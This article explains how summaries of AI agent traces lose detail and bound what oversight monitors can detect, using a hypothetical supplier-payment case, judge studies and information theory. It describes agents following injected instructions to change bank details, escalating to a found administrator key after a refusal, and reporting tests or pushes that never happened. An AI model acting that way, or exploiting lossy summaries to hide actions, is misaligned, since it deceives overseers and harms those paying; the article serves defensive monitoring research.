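# How lossy translation of AI agent activity logs limits what oversight can detect

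## Agent activity records and how they become summaries

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files, filling in forms or sending requests to other software, using each result to choose its next action. Every agent can leave a record of this activity, but the people responsible for the agent seldom read all of it. Instead, they read a short summary written by a person or a program. They won't see what the summary omits or gets wrong unless they check the record, which is sometimes unavailable.

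People rely on summaries of agent activity records because the records are long. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that an agent fixing a problem in a software project often takes more than 40 steps. A long task can fill over 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers and found a median of 59 actions per session. The agent's closing message, which is what a developer typically reads, made a median of four claims.

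### What a trace holds

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the instruction to the final message. During a run, the program around the model repeatedly sends the model everything said and done so far, receives a response, executes any action the response specifies and adds the result to the history. The trace is the fullest available record of one run, with its inputs, outputs, actions and results in order. Much of the research literature calls it a trajectory, though usage varies. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which proposes a database of such records, treats the agent's configuration and the measurements from the underlying computer as separate data alongside the trajectory.

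A trace can begin with the user's instruction and the standing instructions from whoever built the agent, and it can include the model's visible reasoning. It records tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run a command, use a program or query a service, along with their arguments and results. If the agent operates a desktop, the trace includes screenshots and graphical interface (GUI) events such as clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. It also records system events, such as timings, errors and permissions.

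Parts of an agent's activity record can be hard to interpret without the others. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for letting Claude models operate a desktop, a click consists of the name left_click and a pair of screen coordinates, such as 512, 742. The application that performs the click can return only "OK". A reader needs the screenshot to know whether the click landed on Save or Delete. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of desktop agents whose runs average 55.1 steps, overlays each action on its screenshot before human or model judges see it, because coordinates alone are hard to interpret.

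Even the fullest available trace may not show why an agent acted or whether anyone had allowed it to. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reasoning that a customer can read in a Claude trace is a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the raw text, and recent models leave out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings but much less often keep the agent's reasoning or permissions.

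### A supplier's address

In a hypothetical case, a clerk tells an agent to correct a supplier's postal address in the company's accounting software. Over 40 steps, the agent captures screenshots, clicks through menus, types the new address, and makes one API call, a request that goes directly to the accounting software without passing through the screen. That call corrects the address and also replaces the supplier's bank account number.

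The summary reads "Updated the supplier's details".

Every word of the summary is true, but the company will pay the supplier's next invoice into a different account, and a manager who reads only the summary has no reason to check. The agent might have followed a malicious instruction in a document it opened, or it might have sent back an entire out-of-date copy of the supplier's record. The summary doesn't contain enough information to tell which happened, though the trace might.

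### From run to verdict

An API call goes through up to seven steps before anyone judges it: capture, conversion to a common format, redaction and truncation, sampling, summarising, aggregation over many runs, and review. Real systems skip some or change the order.

Capture is the step in which software records the agent's activity. Some logging software hooks into the agent's own program, and some sits outside it, where requests pass to other systems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, build their records from spans. A span is a structured log entry for one operation, with a name, start, end and attributes. It also points to the operation that triggered it, so a reader can see which model response led to which tool call. Capture can lose anything the software was not configured to record, and according to the survey of log analysis, later processing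 cannot faithfully recover it. For example, Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, states that the entry containing a tool's output exists only for calls that return successfully, and that reading an image produces no such entry.

Agent frameworks write their logs in different formats, which are usually then converted to a common one. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, for example, is intended to hold the complete history of messages, tool executions and feedback from the environment. Conversion can lose any distinction that the new format, or the program that writes to it, does not record. NeMo Flow, a software library that exports to ATIF, skips the event that marks the start of a tool's execution and takes the tool call from the model's response instead, so the export keeps the request but loses the separate evidence that the tool began to run. The protocol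 in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) goes further and reduces every component of a run to two text fields, one for its source and one for its content. This preserves the text of a tool call well enough, but an image must be converted to text or left out.

Redaction removes sensitive content, and truncation cuts long content short. Either can remove the value that made an action harmful. By default, Claude Code's spans redact the user's prompt, the details of tool inputs and the content that tools handle. An administrator can choose to include this content, in which case the software cuts each value at 60 KB unless configured otherwise, and adds a marker and the original length so that a reader can tell something is missing. If the accounting agent had the same defaults, its log would show which tool it called and how long the call took, but no address or account number.

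Sampling keeps the records of only some runs or events, so it can lose a bad run entirely. If a company keeps one run in a hundred, chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that the supplier run is not kept. Testing practice offers little guidance on how to sample. Huo and colleagues list trajectory sampling among the ad hoc methods that developers use because there is no accepted standard.

A model or a person then writes a summary of the trace, a shorter text in new words that can lose whatever its author considers unimportant. Some systems choose what to condense by its length. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a component that goes through a run step by step and condenses any thought, action or observation longer than a set threshold, aiming to keep the essential behaviour. But length is a poor guide to importance, because a detail such as an account number may be only a few digits in the middle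 of a long block of data.

Summarising can also happen while the agent is still working. In context compaction, the program replaces the earlier part of the agent's working history with a summary so that the run can continue. If the program stores only that working history, compaction shortens the trace too. Programs can also remove old screenshots, which take up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens each. Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and clearing older ones every 25 turns as a reasonable default for many of its models. In a 40-step run with that setting, people can later see the early screens only if the application saved its own copies.

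The alternative to rewording a trace is to extract original passages from it, each with a pointer to where it came from. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) build such an extract for monitors in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. Their program gives each piece of evidence an identifier, keeps its original content and location, and groups related pieces so that a demand, the action and the response appear together. They look for choices that a user would want to know about but probably would not notice, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis, which changes the population the result describes. An extract preserves the original wording of the passages it includes, but it can still leave out the decisive one.

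Aggregation turns many runs into counts, rates or descriptions of groups, and it can lose information about individual runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that aggregate success rates hide unsafe behaviour. For example, a run that corrects a supplier's address would probably count as a success, even if the agent acted unsafely along the way. Some systems combine summarisation with aggregation. In one at Anthropic, a model summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries.

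The last step is review, in which a monitor (a person, program or model) reads records of a run to decide whether something went wrong. Two rates describe its performance: recall, the share of bad runs it flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless runs it flags. Even when the record is complete, a monitor can miss a detail through inattention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full reading.

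### Five kinds of error

A text can depart from a trace in five ways. The table applies each of them to the supplier run.

| Error | What happens | What the summary might read |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An event or detail leaves no mark in the text | "Corrected the supplier's postal address" |
| Merging | Separate events become one | "Made one edit to the supplier's record" |
| Vaguer wording | A general term replaces a specific one | "Updated the supplier's details" |
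| Wrong translation | The text describes a real event as something it was not | "Confirmed the supplier's bank account" |
| Invented content | The text reports something that did not happen | "Checked the new address with the supplier" |

Omission is by far the most common kind of loss, and some of it is unavoidable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim in an agent's closing message to the log of its actions and found that the message referred to about one action in eleven. They point out that a message covering every action would be as long as the log. Which actions are omitted matters more than how many.

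Merging entries and making their wording vaguer can both be deliberate. NeMo Flow combines consecutive tool results into a single entry, which is a problem only when someone needs to know which result came from which call. One prompt in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) tells a model to replace file paths, web addresses and identifiers with placeholders that give only their type. This suits the prompt's purpose, which is to describe a piece of workflow in general terms, but an account number would become little more than the words "account number", and the old and new numbers would look the same. The prompt does keep references to the source, so a reader with access to the original could still look the number up.

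Summaries of agent activity often go wrong because what the agent meant to do differs from what happened on the screen. *Computer use tool* warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour by desktop agents, therefore prompts its summarising model to treat the screenshots as the truth and to note where the agent's account conflicts with them.

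Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give two examples of invented content. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contains no push. The researchers think an agent in such cases may well have "believed" it had reached the state it described, and reported it as if someone had observed it.

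Anyone with the trace can refute a wrong translation or an invention, because it is false. Omission, merging and vaguer wording are harder to catch because they can leave every sentence true, as in the supplier case, and then checking the summary for false statements won't reveal them.

### Who writes the summary

The agent itself writes many of these texts. A work report is its own account of what it did, delivered to its user or to another agent. The agent can draw on its whole working history, or as much as compaction has left. It also has a plan, which seems to influence the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported claims into six broad types and compared the sequences. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). This comparison covers only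 the order of broad action types, so it does not show that the reports were false. Still, the plan in the supplier run was to correct an address, and a report that resembled the plan would mention an address.

A second model can write the summary instead of the agent. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a model receives the screenshots from before and after each action and writes a concise account of the action and the "meaningful changes". This has the advantage of not relying on the agent's own account, but the model has to select which changes are meaningful, and it can include things that are not in the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to list the intentions that agents had stated in their prose, then checked 171 of the listed items by hand and found that the agents had not stated 33 of them.

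The third way to produce summaries is with a fixed program, which applies the same rules every time, so its mistakes are at least repeatable and an engineer can find them in the code. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a converter that looks for signs of warnings and errors in each step's output and labels a step "ok" if it matches no rule. An API call that replaces a bank account number and returns normally would be labeled "ok" unless someone had written a rule for it. The label means only that no rule matched, but a monitor that reads it later may take it to mean that the step was checked and found to be fine.

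In the supplier case, if the logging system never captured the contents of the API call, no summary of the log could report the new account number. If the system captured the contents but passed on only "Updated the supplier's details", the monitor still would not see the number, although an investigator with a reason to search could find it later. Keeping the contents of every call requires storage and raises privacy concerns, and showing all of it to a monitor takes money and attention. Designers of oversight systems disagree about both what to record and what to show a monitor.

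## What disappears when screens, clicks and API calls become text

Screenshots, clicks and API calls each lose different details when translated into text. Other details are already missing from the raw record, which doesn't capture everything that happened.

### Screenshots

A screenshot records the position of everything on the screen, but a sentence describing it usually doesn't. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked an agent for the product in the second row, second column of a shop page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, then wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. A judge (a model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the task succeeded) had that reasoning but no screenshot, and it judged the run successful.

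Small print is just as easy to lose. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found an agent that reported a 6.2% gain on an image-captioning measure, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The agent's text contained only the wrong figure, so catching the error required the screenshot. The researchers think even people would probably miss it.

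The screenshot may also be too blurry to show small text. Anthropic's sample code for Claude shrinks large screenshots to about 1.15 million pixels. A 4K display has 8.3 million, so the image keeps roughly one pixel in seven, and letters 12 pixels high shrink to between four and five. Claude can zoom in on a region to read file names or status bars at full resolution. If it didn't zoom and the application kept only the reduced copies, nobody can read that text later.

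Descriptions of screens tend to omit warnings because warnings seldom bear on the question being answered. Suppose the accounting software in the supplier case displays a banner with a request for staff to confirm new bank details by telephone. "The supplier page, with the new address filled in" would be an accurate description of that screen, even though it omits the banner. The bank details might be further down the page and would not appear in a screenshot unless the agent scrolled down.

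The visual record can also miss what happens between screenshots. Claude can send several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and only the screenshot has to return an image. A dialog box that opens and closes before the screenshot leaves no visual record. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve consequential actions to ask before each one runs, because a single response can carry out an entire multistep operation.

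Even when the decisive screenshot exists, it may come long before the end of the run. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone task in which the agent chose a park and gave an answer that read well. A map 18 steps earlier showed a closer park, but two of three judges passed the run.

### Accessibility trees

Most interfaces can also provide a text description called the accessibility tree, which exists mainly so that screen readers can read the interface aloud to blind users. It lists the elements of a page or window as a nested outline, each with a role (such as button or text box), a name and properties such as its current value. In the supplier case, one line might be `textbox "Account number", value "40718823"`.

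The tree can hold more than the picture. It includes page structure and hidden attributes, as Lù and colleagues point out, and in a browser it commonly covers parts of the page that a user would have to scroll to see. In a shopping example from Sun, Yu and colleagues, the final screen showed cheap shoes, but the tree showed a keyword search page instead of the category page the task called for, and it listed prices above the limit.

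It also usually omits colour, font size, overlapping windows and the content of any chart that has no text label. An outline may list the products on a page in order without giving their rows and columns, so it might not have settled the question about the second row. Much depends on the application's developers, because an icon they didn't name appears as a nameless button.

Full trees are long, so software trims them. *VeriCUA* drops nameless elements that have no properties, cuts names at 110 characters, returns at most 150 lines per reading and notes how many elements it left out. Recording intervals add further gaps. The recorder behind *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a collection of computer sessions, saves a new tree when focus moves to another window, or when the existing tree has changed after a 15-second cooldown. If a value changes and then reverts between saves, the file may not show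 the change.

### Clicks and keystrokes

A reader needs the matching screenshot and its scale to tell what an entry such as "left_click at (412, 630)" clicked. Claude's coordinates refer to pixels in the screenshot it received, and the application converts them for the real display. On a 1,512 by 982 pixel display, Anthropic's sample code would convert (412, 630) to roughly (468, 716). A reader who plotted the logged coordinates on a full-size capture would mark a spot about 100 pixels from the real click, far enough to land on a different button.

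Some events don't even include a position. Claude may click without giving coordinates, and the click then lands wherever the pointer already is. Its typing goes to whatever element has the keyboard focus, so the entry `type "40718823"` records the digits but not whether they went into the account number field or a search box. Four presses of Tab followed by Enter are even harder to interpret, because their effect depends on the order of fields in a form.

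Someone with the screenshots can summarize the record as "clicked Save", which is easier to read but leaves out most of what a reviewer would check. The page may have two Save buttons, one for the address and one for payment details. The agent may have clicked before it finished typing or before the page loaded. The click may also never have happened. Anthropic tells developers to have their applications skip the remaining actions in a response after one fails, and mark them as not executed. A summary based on the requested actions would still include a skipped click.

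A screenshot from the wrong moment causes a similar mistake. Some datasets pair each action with the screenshot taken before it, and others with the one taken after. The verifier in *VeriCUA* accepts only the later screenshot as evidence of an action's result. The earlier one shows, at most, what the agent intended.

Click records can be more specific. *Tactile* (2026), a system that helps agents operate desktop software, gives each possible target an identifier, its role or text, its state, its position and a note of how the system found it. From a text summary of such an entry, a reviewer could learn that the agent pressed the enabled Save button beside the payment details.

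### API calls and commands

API calls and commands are already text, so a program can copy them exactly. They lose information only when someone shortens or rewords them.

Most of an API call's meaning is in its arguments. "Updated supplier 118" could describe a request that changes one postcode or one that replaces all thirty fields of the record. The response body often contains the updated record, which gives a reviewer a second chance to notice a wrong value, but it is also likely to be the longest part of the entry and an obvious part to cut.

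The identity behind a call and any failed attempts can matter more than the result. For example, the agent might send its request under the clerk's login and get error 403 (forbidden). It might then find an administrator's key in a configuration file, resend the request with it and get 200 (success). "Updated the supplier's record" would be true of this run too. A security reviewer would want to know about the refusal and the change of identity, but a summary of outcomes would probably omit both.

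A text summary can also hide repeated actions. In one *VeriCUA* case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The phone's media store listed all three, but two simpler verifiers accepted the run. The summary "recorded a video" would fit either one clip or three. Software also commonly keeps only the beginning or end of long command output, and agents often filter output before they read it, so an error in the middle can be lost while the command still appears to have finished normally.

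### The supplier run, record by record

The agent in the supplier case typed the new address on the screen, but it changed the bank account through an API call. The table lists what each record of that run would contain.

| Record | Contents | What it reveals about the bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and accessibility trees | The address form before and after typing | Nothing, unless the agent opened the payment details after the API call |
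| GUI events | Clicks through menus and the typed address | Nothing, because the change bypassed the interface |
| API call without its contents | Time, destination and success code | Only that the agent sent something to the accounting software |
| API call with its arguments | Every field that the agent sent | The new account number |

A reviewer could detect the change from the bank account number in the body of the request, but not from a more careful description of the 40 screens. The number's presence alone is suspicious because the task was about a postal address. To confirm that the number is new, the reviewer also needs the old one, which might appear in an earlier response or in the accounting software's change history.

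### Judges with pictures and judges with text

Several research groups have tested how much the form of a record matters. They gave judges the same agent runs in different forms, then compared the judges' verdicts on whether the agent had completed its task with reference labels, usually from people.

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, drawn from five test sets. Their judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final page as a screenshot or an accessibility tree. They focused on precision, the share of runs the judge accepted that the experts also considered successful. Sun, Yu and colleagues gave three other judges 715 web runs, first with trees and screenshots together and then with trees alone. They also varied the input to their own verifier, which chooses what to inspect. A dash in the table means the study gives no figure for that combination.

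| Judge | Measure | Screenshots | Trees | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Lù and colleagues) | Precision | 68.1% | 69.8% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (same study) | Precision | 69.4% | 68.8% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (same study) | Precision | 64.5% | 61.5% | 62.1% |
| CUAJudge (Sun, Yu and colleagues) | Accuracy | – | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| TRM (same study) | Accuracy | – | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| OS-Themis (same study) | Accuracy | – | 77.3% | 75.4% |
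| VeriCUA (same study) | Accuracy | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Text did about as well as images in most of these comparisons. The clearest loss is in VeriCUA's own results, which were 3.3 points lower with trees alone, but the paper doesn't say how many runs that figure is based on. The labels in that study also came from the test set's automatic checkers. Lù and colleagues found that such checkers marked as successful only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful, so a difference of a point or two means little.

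Results for captions are more mixed. Lù and colleagues tested a judge with either a model's caption of the final screenshot or the screenshot itself. Its precision was 67.7% with the caption and 67.6% with the screenshot. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks that require looking at images, precision was 56.0% with the caption and 61.2% with the screenshot. On a set of office tasks, precision was higher with the caption.

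Summaries of changes did much worse. In a judge called NNetNav, one model describes what changed between successive accessibility trees, and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B gives a verdict from those descriptions. NNetNav's precision was 52.5%, the lowest in the study. Llama 3.3 reached 67.7% in the researchers' simpler judge, which reads the final tree directly along with the agent's reasoning and actions. The two judges also use different prompts and scoring rules, so summarising may not explain the whole 15-point gap, but this is still the most direct evidence here that summarising a record can make a judge less precise.

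Judges may have performed similarly with screenshots and trees because the trees contain what a judge needs, or because the judges make poor use of screenshots. GPT-4o mini's results support the second explanation, because its precision was still 60.7% when it had neither a screenshot nor a tree and relied on the agent's own text.

Larger tests have had similar results. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs from the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, with three people labelling each run. Judges received the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text of the reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas rerunning a judge on the same input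 reversed 6–9%.

The near tie between text and images may reflect how the models used the screenshots more than what the screenshots contained. On 284 especially hard runs, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, no better than a judge that rejected everything. Judges had more trouble with failures that depended on reading the screen than with failures of planning, which are visible in the agent's text. Sun, Cheng and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, so a confident closing claim can mislead them.

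Choosing the right screenshots seems to help more than adding screenshots. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks across 136 live websites, and had at least two people label each run. Their automated judge, WebJudge, lists the key requirements of the task, scores every screenshot for relevance, and then judges the run from the most relevant ones and the list of actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with the human labels 85.7% of the time, compared with 79.5% for a judge given only the final screenshot and 78.7% for one given all the screenshots.

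WebJudge's advantage was greater on long runs, where the final screenshot missed earlier steps and the full set overloaded the model. The comparison is imperfect because the judge with all the screenshots had no list of actions and relied on the agent's final answer, which was sometimes false. Still, WebJudge makes its final decision from selected original screenshots rather than a summary. *StructAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long computer tasks, suggests similar reliability with a newer model. Its WebJudge-style judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs.

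Rosset and colleagues went further and selected screenshots separately for each requirement of a task. They compared their verifier with WebJudge on two sets of human-labelled runs, using GPT-5.2 for both. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 81% of the 140 runs in one set and 88% of the 106 in the other, compared with 64% and 74% for WebJudge. It accepted only 1% and 8% of the failed runs, but it also rejected almost a third of the successful ones. The two verifiers differ in other ways too, so the choice of screenshots can't explain all of the improvement.

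Their verifier also scores each run twice, first from the agent's actions and claims alone and then with screenshots, and treats any discrepancy as a possible sign of an unsupported claim. After reading its explanations, annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions because the agent had set the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the results.

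Some evidence appears in neither the screenshot nor the tree of interface elements. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of model judges, notes that a judge with a fixed set of inputs can't fetch missing evidence, such as the result of running code. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that their verifier's accuracy on Android phones rose from 77.0% to 90.5% when it could read files and databases as well as inspect the screen. Every additional correct decision depended on reading a file or database.

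Network requests may help in a similar way. The judge in *WebRetriever* (2026) reads the requests that a web page sends, which can show whether a site applied a filter when the screenshot is unclear. It agreed with people on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web runs from three agents, compared with 87.2% for a version of WebJudge. The two judges used different models, so the requests may explain only part of the gain. Still, this kind of record would have shown the supplier's new account number.

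Most of these tests would probably count the supplier run as a success, since the agent did correct the address. *AgentRewardBench* is more relevant to the supplier problem because its experts also marked runs where the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. GPT-4o mini caught 32% of those runs with a screenshot, 71% with only the accessibility tree and 76% with neither. It caught more by flagging far more runs, and about 93% of its flags were false alarms in all three cases.

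## Why a monitor cannot recover a detail the summary dropped

A summary such as "Updated the supplier's details" can read the same whether or not the run was bad. When it does, giving the monitor a stronger model or a better prompt won't help it judge the run, though either may help with other misjudgments.

Partial omission is harder to reason about. If the summariser mentions the bank account in only some runs, the monitor will catch some of the bad runs. Information theory and statistics give an exact limit on how well it can detect them.

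### The data processing inequality

Let H record whether a run was bad, let X be the trace, and let S be a summary made from X alone, meaning that the summariser has no other information about H. The summariser can choose its words at random, as language models do, as long as the randomness is unrelated to H.

Mutual information, written I(H;X), measures how much reading X reduces uncertainty about H on average. It is zero if the trace is no help, and it equals the whole of the initial uncertainty if the trace always settles the question. The data processing inequality is

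I(H;S) ≤ I(H;X)

In words, a summary can't contain more information about whether a run was bad than the trace it came from. The proof takes one line, which adds up the information in the trace and the summary together in two different orders:

I(H;X) + I(H;S|X) = I(H;S) + I(H;X|S)

The term I(H;S|X) is the information about H that the summary S would add for someone who has already read the trace X. It is zero because the summary came from the trace, so I(H;S) = I(H;X) − I(H;X|S). The subtracted term is exactly the information about H that the summary lost, which a reader could still learn by opening the trace. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the summary keeps everything in the trace that bears on H.

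The same inequality applies to every later step. If a second model expands the summary, the new text may be more specific, but any account number that wasn't in the summary is a guess.

### The limit on recall and false alarms

Bits of information are hard to convert into missed runs. A related bound uses the monitor's two error rates directly. For any monitor that reads only S,

recall − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P_bad, P_harmless)

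P_bad is the probability distribution of summaries of bad runs, and P_harmless is the distribution of summaries of harmless runs. TV is the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same set of summaries. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no summary could come from both.

A monitor in effect divides all possible summaries into a set it flags and a set it doesn't. Recall is the probability that a bad run's summary falls in the flagged set, and the false alarm rate is the same probability for a harmless run. The difference between them can't exceed the total variation distance, which is by definition the largest such difference for any set of summaries. A monitor that decides partly at random averages over several flagged sets, so it can't do better than the best of those sets would alone.

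*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) applies this standard result to any check that reads a reduced record of a run. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states it as a limit on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless runs that the monitor correctly passes. Balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. A monitor reaches that limit by flagging every summary that is more probable for a bad run than for a harmless one.

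Summarising can't increase the total variation distance. Anyone with the traces could summarise them and apply the summary monitor's rule, so they could achieve any combination of recall and false alarms that is possible with summaries.

### A million supplier runs

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs on supplier records, and 100 of the runs are bad. The trace shows a changed bank account in 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the harmless ones, since suppliers sometimes change banks. Nothing else in the trace separates the two groups. When the account has changed, the summary mentions it 30% of the time.

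A monitor that reads the traces can achieve a gap between recall and false alarm rate of at most 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. The summaries mention the bank account in 27% of bad runs and 0.3% of harmless ones, so a monitor that reads only the summaries can achieve a gap of at most 0.27 − 0.003 = 0.267. The table shows the results when a monitor flags every run in which it sees a changed account.

| | Monitor reads traces | Monitor reads summaries |
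|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 90 | 27 |
| Bad runs missed | 10 | 73 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 9,999 | About 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is the same in both columns because the summaries drop true and false alarms in equal proportion. A team that investigated every alarm would have 70% less work at the same precision, and could easily mistake the switch to summaries for an improvement.

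Spot checks would probably not correct that impression. The 73 missed runs are among about 997,000 that the monitor didn't flag, so a reviewer who opened the traces of 1,000 of those runs at random would have about a 7% chance of finding at least one missed run.

Making the monitor flag more runs doesn't solve the problem either. To catch 90 bad runs from the summaries, it would have to flag every summary that mentions a bank account and a random 86% of the rest, raising about 863,000 false alarms. Measured by mutual information, the trace removes about 37% of the uncertainty about whether a run was bad, compared with about 10% for the summary.

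The assumption of a constant 30% favours the monitor. An agent that wrote its own summaries after following a malicious instruction might mention the change less often in bad runs. If it mentioned the change in only 5% of bad runs, the monitor would catch four or five of the 100, with as many false alarms as before.

### Other decisions

Besides raising an alarm, an overseer might hold a payment for a day or telephone the supplier, and each choice has its own drawbacks. The statistician David Blackwell proved that the summary can't be a better guide than the full log for any of these decisions.

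*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" for any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown fact. If someone could reproduce the results of experiment B by adding randomness to the result of experiment A, then A is at least as good as B for every decision, however bad each mistake would be. A summary is reproduced from the trace in this way, so the trace is experiment A and the summary is experiment B. *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online QuantEcon tutorial, states that every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with A as with B. A Bayesian decision maker is someone who updates probabilities on the evidence and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

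In the supplier example, a monitor with the traces could discard 70% of its alarms at random and match the monitor with the summaries, catching 27 bad runs on average with about 3,000 false alarms. The monitor with the summaries cannot reproduce the trace monitor's results, because the summaries lack the detail it would need.

Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a run was bad. If one record is at least as good as another for every decision, then adding randomness to the better one can reproduce the worse one. Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that for such questions the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. An engineer could therefore compare records by plotting the best recall each allows at every false alarm rate. The curve for summaries never rises above the curve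 for the traces they came from. The curves for two different summaries may cross, in which case the better choice depends on how serious a false alarm is.

### Faults that look like normal operation

Control engineers faced the same problem in cars and heating systems. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) describes how Ford wanted to identify faulty components while a car was running, and how Johnson Controls wanted to do the same in heating and ventilation systems whose parts are hard to reach. Both had limited sensor data. A heating system might have one sensor for flow and another for pump pressure, and a program had to infer from those readings whether a valve was stuck.

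In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan formally defined a fault as diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence with certainty within a bounded number of later events. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) states that detection by a given deadline is impossible to guarantee if and only if some faulty run and some faultless run produce the same observations up to that deadline.

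Bollig illustrates this with systems that normally emit the signal p at every step and can suffer an error that the observer doesn't see directly. If the signal r always appears two steps after an error, the observer can infer that the error occurred. If the system just keeps emitting p after an error, the observer can never detect it. In another system, r always follows an error eventually, so the observer will detect it, but there is no limit on how long that can take.

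In the supplier case, the summary "Updated the supplier's details" can follow a faulty run or a faultless one, so the fault isn't diagnosable from the summary. A supplier's complaint about an unpaid invoice would reveal the fault, as r does, but by then the money would be gone. Requiring every summary to list each changed payment field would make the account change diagnosable, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had authorised the change.

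A summariser that only sometimes mentions a detail is like an unreliable sensor. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) uses a definition of diagnosability for such sensors that requires every run that could have produced the same readings to contain the fault. Summarisers that mention a changed account 99% and 30% of the time both fail this standard, because a summary without a mention could still have come from either kind of run. The total variation bound does separate them, with a best gap of 0.881 for the first and 0.267 for the second. Xu warns against confusing the two ideas. A single ambiguous pair of runs rules out certainty, but a monitor can still do well on average if such pairs are rare.

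Engineers can check a system's diagnosability before deploying it. They run two copies of the system's model side by side and look for a faulty run and a faultless run that give the same observations. Language model agents have no finite model to search this way, but a developer could use the same idea to test a summariser. The developer would take a real trace, insert an unauthorised account change into a copy, summarise both versions several times and check whether the summaries differ.

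Privacy engineers often want the opposite of diagnosability. A secret event is opaque if an observer can never be sure it happened, and Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability. Removing every sign of an account change from a log therefore protects a fraudulent agent as much as it protects the supplier. Redacting only the digits, while still recording that the field changed, preserves more of a monitor's ability to detect the change.

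### Traces with gaps

Runtime verification checks a system's events against a set of rules while the system runs. Most methods assume the monitor sees every relevant event. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) deals with traces with missing events.

One example is a Mars rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, 90% of messages are routine pings, 5% are orders to go to maximum speed, 3% are orders to stop and 2% are orders to slow down. If a message doesn't arrive, the rover knows that Earth sent one but not which one. The method in this example keeps every possible state along with its probability, so after one lost message there is a 3% chance that the rover should have stopped. After ten lost messages in a row, the chance that all ten were pings is only 35%.

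Earlier researchers applied similar reasoning to gaps left by sampling. According to Ancona and colleagues, Stoller and colleagues used a statistical model of the monitored program to fill these gaps and estimate the probability that a run obeyed a rule. Joshi and colleagues developed an algorithm that determines whether a monitor can check a given rule soundly despite temporary losses.

These methods have two advantages that a monitor reading a summary usually lacks. The rover can detect where a message is missing because messages arrive on a schedule, whereas a summary that omits an API call normally gives no sign of the gap. The rover also has reasonable probabilities for what it missed. A monitor could estimate how often bank details change in supplier runs, but any particular gap is most likely something ordinary, so a monitor that fills in the missing call with its best guess will conclude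 that the agent changed an address.

### A better reader or a fuller record

The bounds describe the best possible monitor, and real monitors often do much worse. So it matters whether a monitor misses bad runs because the record lacks the evidence or because the monitor doesn't use it.

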